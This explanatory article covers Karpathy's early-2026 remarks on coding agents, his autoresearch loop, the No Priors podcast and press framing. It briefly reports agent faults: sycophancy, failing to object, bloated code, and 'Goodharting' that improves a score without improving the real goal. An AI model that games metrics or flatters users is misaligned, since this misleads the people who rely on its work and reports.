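# How the press and developers received Andrej Karpathy's early-2026 remarks on coding agents

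## Who is Andrej Karpathy, and what are coding agents?

Andrej Karpathy (born 1986) is a Slovak-Canadian artificial intelligence researcher and teacher. He was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later directed AI at the carmaker Tesla. In early 2026 he said that coding agents had begun to work in December 2025, and that he had almost stopped typing code himself. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in words and then writes, runs, tests and corrects code by itself. Some outlets reported his remarks as a warning that the "coding era is over" and that AI will replace engineers.

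### Career and audience

Karpathy took his first degree at the University of Toronto, where he attended classes taught by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He then earned his doctorate at Stanford, where he designed the university's first course on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Enrolment in the course grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. According to his website, he was a research scientist at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017 and director of AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, then worked at OpenAI again from 2023 to 2024. At Tesla he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In July 2024 he founded Eureka Labs, an education company. He also posts long lectures on YouTube about how language models work.

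By March 2026 Karpathy had 1.9 million followers on X. In *'The Karpathy Loop'*, a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2026) wrote that people treat almost anything Karpathy says about AI as "either gospel or prophecy". This partly explains why a programmer's notes on his own working habits became international news.

Karpathy did not work for an AI laboratory at the time. Kahn described him in mid-March as an independent researcher and the founder of Eureka Labs. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he had joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he joined the team responsible for pre-training, the very large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge, and was to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Fortune (2026) linked the job to autoresearch,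 his March project in which an agent runs machine-learning experiments in a loop without human involvement.

When Karpathy made his early-2026 remarks, he did not work for a company that sold a coding agent. Readers who now see the remarks attributed to Karpathy "of Anthropic" could easily mistake them for a vendor's advertising. He had previously worked at OpenAI, whose agent, Codex, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, and he praised both products.

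### How a coding agent works

Every coding agent contains a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue the text it is given. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly supply "mat". Code is text too, so a model can write it. But a model alone cannot open a file or check whether its code runs.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes a coding agent as a harness around a model. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model tools it can call, such as ones for reading a file, changing lines in it, or running a command. It sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools, and the model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out any requested action, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which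 then picks the next step. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives a shorter definition: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on refunded orders, and a developer describes the fault to a coding agent in one sentence. The agent searches the code for the places that calculate tax, writes a short plan, edits one function and runs the shop's automated tests. Two of them fail. The harness adds the error messages to the model's input, the model proposes a different edit, and the harness runs the tests again. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops and reports what it tried, and the developer may not have to type anything more.

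The running and rereading distinguish these systems from a chatbot that prints code for someone to paste. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, called the ability to exercise code and correct errors a "genuine step change", and suggested thinking of coding agents as brute-force tools for finding solutions. So they do best where something can check the result. An agent with good tests catches many of its mistakes within seconds. But if the tests cover the wrong thing, or the developer asked for the wrong thing, the loop can produce bad code without reporting an error.

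Another difficulty is that the text in the loop grows with every step, and a model can take in only so much of it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness therefore needs strategies for managing the text it gives the model.

All of this existed before December 2025. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex, which works on the user's own machine, in April of that year, according to the company's own account in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). Karpathy claimed that in December the loop started to stay coherent over large tasks.

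Autocomplete is the older and more limited form of help. The programmer types a few letters at the right place in a file, the model proposes the rest of the line or block, and the programmer accepts it or types something else. Karpathy explained why he liked this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do). He said that pointing to a spot in the code and typing a few characters conveys a lot of information, whereas describing the same change in English is "too much typing". With autocomplete, the programmer still designs the code and decides where each piece goes. With an agent, the programmer describes a result, and the agent chooses which files to change and in what order.

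### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

Karpathy has named two ways of working with these tools. He introduced the first name, "vibe coding", in a February 2025 post about describing what you want and letting the model do the work, while barely reading the code. A year later he called the post a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet". Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year for 2025.

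By March 2025, Willison was already complaining that people used "vibe coding" for any code a language model had written, when Karpathy had meant code that the person had not even reviewed. Willison called this "semantic diffusion", a term he borrowed from the software writer Martin Fowler for a word losing its definition as it spreads through a community. Karpathy replied that definitions would take time to settle, and that he himself rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code. He also used the phrase loosely, applying it to agents in general in the October interview.

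On 4 February 2026, to mark the anniversary of vibe coding, Karpathy proposed calling the professional version "agentic engineering", in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that vibe coding had suited throwaway projects and demos because the models of the time were not good enough for much else. Professionals were now increasingly programming through agents by default, "except with more oversight and scrutiny". He chose "agentic" because 99% of the time the person is not writing the code directly but directing and overseeing agents, and "engineering" to stress that the work takes expertise that people can learn and improve. He wrote that its goal was to gain the leverage of agents without any compromise on the quality of the software.

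*Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), an essay published the same day, argued that "vibe coding" had come to mean both weekend hacks and disciplined work under human oversight, and that the confusion was doing real damage. The distinction matters for the later headlines because, three weeks before the post that the March coverage quotes, Karpathy had written that he expected people to stop typing most code and, in the same few lines, had described a skilled job for them to do.

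### His change of mind, October 2025 to January 2026

Patel began the October interview by asking why Karpathy spoke of a decade of agents and not a year of agents. Karpathy answered that he used Claude and Codex daily and found them extremely impressive, but that the industry was over-predicting. He thought of an agent as something close to a hired employee or intern. He said people don't give Claude or Codex that kind of job because "they just don't work". In his view, they were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly, and did not remember what someone had told them. He guessed that fixing all this would take about ten years, which he called an intuition based on some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field.

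His second complaint was more practical and concerned nanochat, his newly released project of about 8,000 lines, which covers every step of building a small chatbot like ChatGPT. He had already written on X that Claude Code and Codex were "net unhelpful" for it, and Patel asked him why. Karpathy said the code was unusual and the models kept treating it as if it were normal. For example, the training routine runs on eight graphics processors that have to keep their calculations synchronized. Programmers commonly use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. They also bloated the code with error handling he did not want and called outdated functions.

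But he had found uses for them on the same project. He let a model write much of a routine report generator. He also used one to rewrite the tokenizer, the part that cuts text into pieces for the model, in Rust, a programming language he knew less well. He fully understood the older version and had tests to compare the two, so the agent had a clear target and a way to check its work. For most things, though, he called autocomplete his "sweet spot".

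His tone changed in late December. Business Today (2025) reported on 28 December that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In the same post, which Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) reprints, he wrote that programmers were contributing less and less of a program themselves. He felt he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year, and he called his failure to do so a "skill issue", gamers' slang for a problem with the player rather than the game. Code with Andrea (2026), a newsletter for app developers, quotes the post's most widely repeated image, a "powerful alien tool" handed around without a manual.

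A month later, Karpathy gave figures in a long set of notes on X. Programmers were discussing the notes by 26 January 2026, in a thread that bigwheels (2026) opened on the forum Hacker News. Karpathy wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his coding manually and 20% with agents. By December, agents did 80%, and the remaining 20% was edits and touch-ups. He called it the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming. He also thought that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, a claim he repeated more bluntly in February.

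These are Karpathy's round figures for his own work, and the "manual" share included autocomplete, so he was not typing every character himself in November. Osmani, writing as addyo in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, added that the flip may apply more to personal and greenfield projects (new software with no existing code or users to protect) than to old systems. That seems a fair guess, because much of Karpathy's public code is his own and fairly new.

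The January notes also list many faults in the models, which The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* sets out in detail. Karpathy wrote that the models no longer made simple syntax errors, but made the conceptual errors of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". They make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking. They fail to ask when something is unclear or to object when they should, and they are still a little sycophantic. They may write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then cut them down as soon as someone asks. He advised anyone with code they care about to "watch them like a hawk". He thought the talk of agent swarms and of no longer needing a code editor was excessive for now, and he predicted a flood of low-quality output on GitHub and elsewhere in 2026. He also noticed that his ability to write code by hand was slowly getting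 worse. For him, the main benefit was less the added speed than being able to take on projects he would not have bothered with before.

Much of this list, including bloated code and misread intentions, also appears in the October interview. But Karpathy had quickly changed his mind about the overall value of coding agents, which were "not net useful" on nanochat in October and a "net huge improvement" to his work in general by January. Comparing the January notes with his line "they just don't work" exaggerates the change, because that line was about something like a full employee, with a memory and the use of a computer. An 80% share of one programmer's coding does not show that agents had become employees by January. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, made a similar distinction within days of the interview. He wrote that agents that could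 replace a human were certainly not arriving in 2025, while coding agents that run tools in a loop "are here already".

The Decoder reported in a headline that Karpathy was coding in English "just three months after calling AI agents useless". "Useless" was the outlet's word. In the October interview he had called the same agents extremely impressive, said he used them daily, and named jobs they did well. The headline is a small example of framing, which means steering readers towards a conclusion by choosing which parts of a story to stress. Framing does not require a false statement. The Decoder's article quotes "they just don't work" correctly but omits the comparison with an employee that gave the quotation its meaning.

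## What did Karpathy write in February and March 2026?

Most of the quotes in the March headlines come from one post that Karpathy published on X on 25 February 2026. Between 5 and 9 March he wrote several more posts about nanochat, a small chatbot project, and the agents he was now using on it. He had found agents "net unhelpful" on that project in October. Some news stories conflated the February and March posts.

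### The February post

Willison (2026) copied Karpathy's opening onto his blog the next day. In it, Karpathy writes that it is hard to communicate how much AI has changed programming in two months. He says the change came "specifically this last December" rather than gradually, and that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Karpathy's full sentence starts with two hedges, "there are a number of asterisks" and then "imo" (in my opinion). NewsX, an Indian news channel, left out both. Its shortened version keeps the word "basically" but reads as a finding, whereas Karpathy had offered an opinion with exceptions.

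He wrote that the models had improved in quality, long-term coherence and tenacity. He doesn't define these terms, but each matches a way in which an agent's loop of editing, running and correcting code can fail. Quality means better code at each step. Coherence means that the fortieth step still fits the plan from the third, even as the text in the loop grows. Tenacity means trying something else when a test fails, instead of giving up or reporting success anyway. As a result, he wrote, agents could "power through large and long tasks", enough to be "extremely disruptive to the default programming workflow".

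A change like this can look sudden even if the models improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks (0.95^50). At 99% per step, it will finish about 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents can go back and repair a bad step. But a programmer who hands over whole tasks would see near-constant failure turn into frequent success, and might well describe it as Karpathy did. He gave no measurements. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he changed his mind after Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were released that winter.

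The "coding era is over" headlines come from a passage further down, where Karpathy writes that programming is becoming unrecognizable. "You're not typing computer code into an editor" as people have since the invention of computers, he writes; "that era is over". The era he means is that of typing code into an editor, and programmers still have a role. In the next sentence he says that people now start up AI agents, give them tasks in English, and spend their time "managing and reviewing their work in parallel".

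Karpathy's February post is too broad even as a remark about typing. Early programmers used switches and punched cards, not editors. More importantly, he wrote in his January notes that edits and touch-ups still made up about a fifth of his coding, and the "you" in the February post generalizes from his habits to the whole profession.

Karpathy then turns to what he thinks skilled people should aim for, in a passage that the anonymous blog gu-log reproduces in *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable*. He recommends setting up long-running "orchestrator Claws" with the right tools, memory and instructions to manage several coding agents at once. ("Claws" alludes to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents.) He writes that the leverage from top-tier agentic engineering "feels very high right now". He ends by saying that this is "nowhere near 'business as usual' time in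 software", and makes no forecast about jobs in the post.

### The camera dashboard

Karpathy's evidence was something he had done the weekend before. He wanted a dashboard that would analyse video from the cameras at his home, running on his own DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work. He gave a coding agent the machine's network address, username and password, followed by a list of jobs, which gu-log prints in full. The agent was to:

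1. Log in and set up SSH keys, which let it connect again without a password.
2. Install vLLM, a program that runs large models and handles requests to them.
3. Download Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that takes in images and video as well as text, and measure its performance.
4. Set up an address on the machine to which other software can send video, and build a basic web page as a dashboard.
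5. Test everything, then register it with systemd, the part of Linux that starts programs and keeps them running.
6. Write notes for its own later use, and a report for Karpathy.

The agent worked for about 30 minutes without Karpathy touching anything. It ran into several problems, fixed them using solutions it found online, and came back with the report. Karpathy wrote that this would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

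The example supports what Karpathy wrote about tenacity, because the agent had to act on a real computer and ran into problems that the prompt didn't cover. But much of the job was installing software and connecting it behind a simple web page. Other people had already written the hard parts, such as the vision model and the software that runs it. This was also a new project with one user, who owned the hardware and could easily see whether the dashboard worked. A failure would probably have bothered only Karpathy. A bank's payment system has old code, many users and faults that may take months to show up, so half an hour with a home camera is weak evidence of how an agent would do there. The weekend is also Karpathy's own estimate of how long the job would have taken him, and one success that he chose to describe doesn't give a success rate.

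gu-log calls the prompt "one English sentence". It reads more like a specification. Someone who had never heard of SSH, vLLM or systemd could not have written it. Perhaps a vaguer request would have worked too, but Karpathy did not try one.

A month later, Karpathy (2026) described how a home project differs from a product. In a post of 26 March he recalled menugen, an app he had built about a year earlier. The hardest part had been the services around the code, such as payments, logins, a database, security and a domain name, rather than the code itself. The camera dashboard did not have to take payments or sign up customers. He looked forward to being able to tell an agent "build menugen" and get the finished, deployed web page. He judged this "just barely technically possible", and thought it would take a redesign from scratch.

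### Caveats and replies

Karpathy explained some of his caveats later in the February post. He wrote that agents were not perfect and needed "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas". They worked best, he said, on well-specified tasks whose results someone could test. The skill was in dividing up a job so that the agent got the parts it could do and the person helped with the rest.

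The condition about testing had already applied to the tokenizer rewrite he described in October. By February he was giving agents much larger jobs, but he still got the best results when there was a way to check their work.

When someone asked under the post how beginners fare, he replied that "in this intermediate state" people go faster if they can be explicit and "actually understand what the AI is doing on your behalf". He said they should also know what tools it has, and what is hard and what is easy. He ended with "It's not magic, it's delegation." His answer implies that people who already know how to program have an advantage, although "intermediate state" suggests that he did not expect it to last unchanged.

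In another exchange, about jobs, an AI developer asked whether "a few chosen prompters" would replace "teams of hundreds of people". Karpathy replied that vibe coders could now get somewhere, but that for the best people deep expertise "may be even more of a multiplier than before", since agents add leverage. NewsX and gu-log give his answer in the same words, but gu-log reduces the question to a remark that programmers are now just "prompters".

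Karpathy's answer fits gu-log's version of the question better, because it is about how much expertise is worth, while the developer in NewsX's version asked how many people a company will need. If one expert with agents can do the work of ten, that expert becomes more valuable, but the company may still cut the team, or may take on ten times the work. Karpathy hedged his answer with "may" and did not say which outcome he expected.

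Another reply leans more towards automation. Karpathy wrote that the goal is to put agents into longer loops and "remove yourself as the bottleneck". He recalled a saying from Tesla, "Every action is error", and wrote that the same now applied to software. gu-log interprets the saying as an assembly-line rule, but since Karpathy worked on driver assistance, it more likely meant that the system has failed whenever the driver has to step in. This reply is in slight tension with his caveat about oversight. The two are compatible if today's agents need oversight and he was working towards removing it, and his March posts show him doing so.

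### Nanochat and the sauna joke

On 5 March Karpathy announced that nanochat could now train a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about two hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. At the end of January it had taken him 3.04 hours and about $73, according to an earlier post that Willison (2026) quoted. OpenAI's original training run had taken a week and cost about $43,000.

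Karpathy attributed the drop in training time from three hours to two mostly to switching the training text from a collection called FineWeb-edu to Nvidia's ClimbMix. Tuning and FP8, a more compact way of storing numbers, also helped, but agents do not explain the drop. Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026), an aggregator's summary of the post, adds that other collections had made the results worse. ClimbMix worked so well immediately that Karpathy was slightly suspicious of it.

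The agents' own contribution was smaller. They worked on a separate branch of the nanochat code, tried out ideas and merged the ones that helped. In about 12 hours they made 110 changes and lowered the validation loss from 0.862415 to 0.858039 without lengthening training. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) gives the same figures. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, and it fell by about half of one per cent on a small, 12-layer version of the model.

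It was still a change from a few weeks before. On 10 February, gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026) had reported his view that agents still could not optimise his code. One remedy gu-log lists is an explicit contract for each experiment, stating which settings an agent may and may not change. By March Karpathy had a set-up with limits of that kind, which gave the agents a narrower job, so better models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

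On 6 March he joked, "ah yes, this is what post-agi feels like :)", added that he had not touched anything, and signed off with "brb sauna" (be right back). Blockchain.News' *Andrej Karpathy Teases Post-AGI Feel With Autonomous Workflow* (2026) gives this wording in one paragraph and a shorter version, without the smiley or the sauna line, in another. NewsX used the shorter version, said the comment suggested "a fully autonomous AI workflow", and went straight on to the camera dashboard.

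Karpathy named no project in the joke, but he was very probably talking about his nanochat agents, which had been lowering a loss figure by fractions of a per cent while he did something else. *Karpathy Thinking Partner*, an unofficial compilation of his posts and interviews, includes the joke with the autoresearch thread of March 2026. The dates also fit, since he wrote it the day after describing agents that improved nanochat on their own and the day before releasing the code for a small version of that set-up. He is much less likely to have meant the dashboard, which he had finished nearly two weeks earlier. Readers need not take the joke as an announcement that AGI had arrived, since in October he had thought AGI was about a decade away.

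### Autoresearch

Karpathy released autoresearch on 7 March. Tan reproduces the announcement in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. In it, Karpathy offered the code to anyone who wanted to play with it over the weekend and called it "Part code, part sci-fi, and a pinch of psychosis :)". He wrote that the aim was to engineer agents that make the fastest research progress indefinitely, without one's own involvement.

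*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), the project's guide, describes the three files that matter. The first prepares the data and scores the models, and nobody changes it. The second is a training program of about 630 lines, which the agent may rewrite. The third contains instructions in plain English and is the only one the human edits. The agent reads the instructions, changes something in the training program, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and discards it otherwise, then tries the next idea. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 in a night.

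The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score means better prediction. Counting by the byte keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces. Under the five-minute limit, a larger model that takes longer per step completes fewer steps, so each step has to improve it more. Karpathy points out that the limit also prevents results from one kind of computer from carrying over to another.

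Tan shows a run of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. In one of them, it halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its internal numbers, so more adjustments fit into the five minutes. A larger run, on eight H100s with the full nanochat code, had produced 29 improvements in 276 experiments.

By 9 March Karpathy had a bigger result, which Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) summarises. The agent had tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that this took about two days on the 12-layer model. The improvements added up and carried over to a 24-layer model, where they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

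The result on the larger model is the most convincing part. With 700 attempts scored on the same text, some changes will look like improvements by luck. But nanochat uses a combined score from 22 other tests to determine whether a model has reached GPT-2's level, so luck on the original text would not have made the larger model reach that level sooner.

About 34 out of every 35 changes failed. This hardly matters in autoresearch, because each failure takes only a few minutes and the loop discards it. Few programmers could work this way. For example, a company cannot try 700 versions of its billing system on customers and keep the best 20. Karpathy was fairly careful to include this limit when he wrote that a swarm of agents could improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

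He made a bolder prediction about AI laboratories in a post that Kahn quotes: "All LLM frontier labs will do this". He granted that it would be "a lot more complex at scale of course", since the laboratories' training code is vastly larger than his 630 lines, but called the rest "just engineering". He expected swarms of agents to tune small models and pass the best ideas up to larger ones, while humans "(optionally)" contributed "on the edges". This leaves less for people to do than anything in the February post, but it applies to tuning language models, where results can be scored, and not to software engineering in general.

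Kahn also points out that the agent adjusted the training of a different, much smaller model rather than improving itself. Others got results with the same method. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on a model trained with company data.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods that laboratories have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search, one of these methods, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. He has a point about the method, since older systems mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try. The results look less different, because many of the changes in Tan's chart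 are to batch sizes, learning rates and the number of layers, which AutoML can also tune.

How well the loop worked also depended heavily on which agent ran it. Latent Space reports that GPT-5.4 did not follow one user's instruction to "LOOP FOREVER", while Claude Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments. Karpathy found that OpenAI's Codex could not run autoresearch properly as it stood. He thought an agent should not need a special command for this: "if I say loop forever, it should just do that".

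## What did he say on the No Priors podcast?

Two weeks after he released autoresearch, Karpathy discussed it with Sarah Guo, a venture capital investor who hosts the podcast No Priors. The 66-minute episode, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), came out on 20 March. Karpathy described more extreme working habits than in the February post and complained more about the agents. He also talked at length about jobs, which the post had not discussed.

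Quoting from the episode takes some care because the available transcripts were generated by software and contain errors. A rough one on the site Hopper keeps every stammer and gets names wrong. A smoother one from the site Versolexis has mistakes that are harder to spot. It replaces OpenAI's Codex with Cursor, a competing product, and nanochat with llm.c, an older Karpathy project.

Versolexis also misattributes the episode's most quotable line, about having to "express my will to my agents for 16 hours a day". Guo says it, repeating from memory what Karpathy told her when she walked into the office one day, found him "really locked in" and asked what he was up to. Versolexis credits her correctly in the interview itself but credits Karpathy in the short trailer at the start. The trailer also gives Guo a remark about running several agent sessions that Karpathy makes a few minutes later,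 so the two names are probably swapped. Karpathy didn't correct Guo and may well have said the line, but it is a remembered remark about one busy period.

### How he was working

Karpathy said that something "flipped" in December, the same 80/20 reversal he had described in January. By March he thought the delegated share was a lot higher still. Versolexis prints "80/20" both times, which loses the reversal. He then said, "I don't think I've typed like a line of code probably since December", which most reports quoted. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, quotes the same sentence and gives the reversed ratio correctly.

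He hedged the sentence with "I don't think" and "probably", and it doesn't quite match his January notes, in which he still made some edits himself. He may have had an agent make even those edits, or he may have been speaking loosely, which seems more likely in a conversation. Which explanation is right matters little to his point, which was how much of his coding had shifted to agents.

He was less convincing about other engineers. He said a random software engineer's default way of building software was completely different as of December, but he offered no evidence. Guo described a team her investment firm works with, whose engineers never write code by hand and whisper to their agents through microphones all day. She had thought they were crazy and now thought they were early. But a team close to a Silicon Valley AI investor isn't representative of software engineers in general.

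Karpathy's example of good practice was Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw. He described a photo of Steinberger in front of a monitor tiled with Codex agents. Each agent takes about 20 minutes to do a task if the prompt is good, and Steinberger moves between around ten open copies of code repositories, assigning work. Karpathy called the units of this work "macro actions". The programmer gives one agent a whole new feature and a second agent another feature that won't interfere with the first, while others do research or plan the next change. The programmer then reviews the results "as best as you can depending on how much you care about that code".

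That last clause makes review a matter of degree, and running many agents at once leaves little time for it. Ten agents that each finish a feature every 20 minutes produce 30 an hour, more than anyone can read closely.

He also said that in January he had built a "claw" to run his house. This is his word for an agent that keeps running in its own part of a computer and acts even when nobody is watching. He named it Dobby, after the house elf in Harry Potter. When he told it that he thought he had Sonos speakers, it scanned his home network, found them without a password, looked up how to control them, and within about three prompts was playing music in the study. Dobby also ran the lights, heating, shades, pool and security cameras, and sent him a WhatsApp message when a FedEx truck pulled up. It replaced six apps. But he had not given it access to his email or calendar, because he was still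 "a little bit suspicious" of the technology and worried about security and privacy.

### "Psychosis" and "skill issue"

Karpathy said he was often in a "state of AI psychosis", by which he meant a restless urge to find out what agents could do before someone else did. He saw people on Twitter trying things that all sounded like good ideas, and he felt "extremely nervous" if he wasn't at the forefront. Other people use "AI psychosis" for something much more serious, the delusions that some users develop in long conversations with chatbots.

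He also said he felt nervous when he had some of his AI subscription left over, because it meant he had not used as many tokens as he could (tokens are the pieces of text that models work with, and companies use them to meter usage). He had felt the same way as a doctoral student when his graphics processors stood idle. When he ran out of tokens on one company's agent, he tried to switch to another's.

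The other phrase, "skill issue", was a self-deprecating joke in his December post. On the podcast he treated it as something like a working assumption. When an agent fails, he said, it feels as though the capability is there and you haven't found a way to string it together. Maybe the file of standing instructions wasn't good enough, or the agent needed a better memory tool. He said this partly explains the "psychosis", because the possibilities are "infinite" and every failure looks like your own fault, so there is always something else to try.

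Blaming the prompt when an agent fails probably helps people get more out of the tools. But it's an obviously flawed way to judge them, because someone who blames every failure on the prompt can never discover that the agent isn't up to the job. Karpathy seemed to see this. Later in the interview he said that you can't yet let agents run all the way "because it doesn't fully work or it's a skill issue", and that it was hard to tell which.

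### The limits he named

About a third of the way through, Guo asked whether people in other fields should now aim for the same kind of loop, with a measure of success and no human in the way. Karpathy answered with what he called caveats. In the rougher transcript, he puts them "on top of" the "psychosis", which Versolexis changes to "the LLM ecosystem".

First, the method suits work with objective measures that are easy to evaluate. His example was rewriting CUDA kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on Nvidia chips. The new version has to behave exactly like the old one and run faster, and a computer can check both. Many other tasks don't fit because, he said, you can't hand a search to autoresearch if you can't evaluate the result. He also expected an unattended loop to do some "Goodharting" (named after Goodhart's law), which means improving the score without improving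 the thing it stands for. He suggested having the system devise more measures to counter this.

His second caveat was that the whole enterprise was "bursting at the seams a little bit". He said there were cracks, and that anyone who tried to go too far ahead would find it "net not useful". He had used almost the same phrase in October about agents on nanochat, and now applied it to overreaching with them.

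He said that working with an agent felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student who had been a systems programmer all their life and a 10-year-old at the same time. People have uneven abilities too, he said, but theirs are "a lot more coupled", so you would hardly ever meet this combination in one person. He would ask for a feature and get back something totally wrong, and the agent would then go round in circles. "I get so frustrated with the agents all the time still", he said. He had just said that he no longer typed code, but the two statements are compatible, because someone who hands nearly everything to agents will also see nearly every way in which agents fail.

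### Why agents are uneven

Karpathy suggested that the cause might be how AI companies train these models, which is partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when a computer can do the scoring, for example by checking whether code runs and passes its tests, but it works badly for what he called "softer" things, such as the nuance of what he had in mind or when to stop and ask him a question.

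He had set out the idea before the December change, in a post of 16 November 2025 that Willison (2026) quotes. He asked how far an AI can "practice" a task, which he said requires the model to be able to start over, make a great many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. Fixing a bug meets these conditions, unlike deciding whether customers want a feature, because a computer can restore the broken code instantly and rerun the tests.

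He illustrated the point with a joke. If you ask a leading model for one, he said, you get the line that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up, and you would have got the same joke three or four years earlier. Yet on a coding task the same models will now "go for hours and move mountains for you". Guo said some research groups believe that a model that gets smarter at code should get smarter at everything. Karpathy thought this was happening a little, but not to "a satisfying amount". Guo also objected that people can be very good at maths and still tell bad jokes, and he granted this.

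One stale joke is weak evidence, and he could not see how the companies trained their models. In an April post that Willison also quotes, he wrote that ChatGPT's free voice mode fumbles easy questions while OpenAI's best paid coding agent can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. His explanation was that code is easy to check and that the largest part of the team works on coding because it is worth more to business customers. The commercial reason improves the hypothesis, because there are plenty of checkable tasks that no company has bothered to train for. It also makes future progress harder to predict from the nature of the work alone, since a company can change its priorities.

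According to Karpathy's argument, agents learn programming tasks fastest when a test can check the result. They should improve more slowly at knowing what to build and at noticing that a request makes no sense, though he did not claim that they would never improve at these.

### What he said about jobs

Guo then asked Karpathy about the job chart he had published a few days earlier. He said he had wanted to feed his own "chain of thought" about which occupations AI might change. He expected work on digital information, the kind people can do from home, to change much faster than physical work, because copying bits is far easier than moving atoms. He said the number of those jobs could rise or fall, depending on "demand elasticity and many other factors".

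Demand elasticity is how strongly demand responds to a change in price. Suppose that agents let each programmer produce twice as much, and that the price of software falls by half. If customers then want twice as much software, the number of programmers stays the same. If they want three times as much, employers need 50% more programmers. If they want only one and a half times as much, a quarter of the jobs disappear. The same gain in productivity can therefore increase or reduce the number of programming jobs.

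Karpathy leaned towards optimism about software jobs. Guo had said that demand for engineers was still rising and that she couldn't tell whether it would last. He replied that software had been scarce and too expensive, so people had bought less than they wanted. Once it gets cheaper, "you have the Jevons paradox". The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Karpathy gave the example of the cash machine, which people feared would put bank tellers out of work. He said it made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. He called this the example people always cite, though economists disagree about how well it holds.

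He called his view of software engineering "cautiously optimistic". It seemed to him that "right now, at least locally", there would be more demand for software. "Locally" here almost certainly means in the near term.

More software does not necessarily require more software engineers, as Karpathy's own house shows. Dobby wrote the code that replaced six apps there, and no company hired anyone to do it. Karpathy said earlier in the interview that such apps "shouldn't even exist", and that within a few years agents would make throwaway software for people who know nothing about programming. The amount of software could then grow enormously while the number of people paid to write it shrank. He did not mention this possibility when he discussed the Jevons paradox. The tellers kept their jobs because each new branch still needed some, so the comparison works for programmers only if new software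 still needs them.

He advised people choosing a career to start by keeping up with the tools, which he said many people dismissed or feared. He described a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which can now be done much faster, and said people should therefore treat AI as mainly an "empowering tool at the moment". He said the long term was really hard to forecast, and that forecasting it was a job for economists and not something he did professionally.

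### The darker part

Karpathy's optimism was limited to the near term. Just after saying that cheap software would create a lot of demand, he turned to the long-term prospects of the people who build AI. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other laboratories employ perhaps a thousand researchers each, and that these researchers are "automating themselves away", which is what they are all trying to do. He recalled walking around OpenAI and asking colleagues whether they realised that "if we're successful" they would all be out of a job. They were building automation for Sam Altman, the chief executive, or for the board, he said, and might be left contributing on the side, which he found unnerving.

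Karpathy said he had not expected autoresearch to work. He had tuned nanochat by hand, with two decades of experience, and thought it was in good shape. Overnight, the agent found that he had forgotten a setting that keeps some of the model's internal numbers from growing too large, and that he had not properly tuned the algorithm that adjusts the model during training. He concluded that researchers were holding the process back. They could add ideas to a queue, but automated workers should try them out, and researchers "shouldn't be touching any of this, really".

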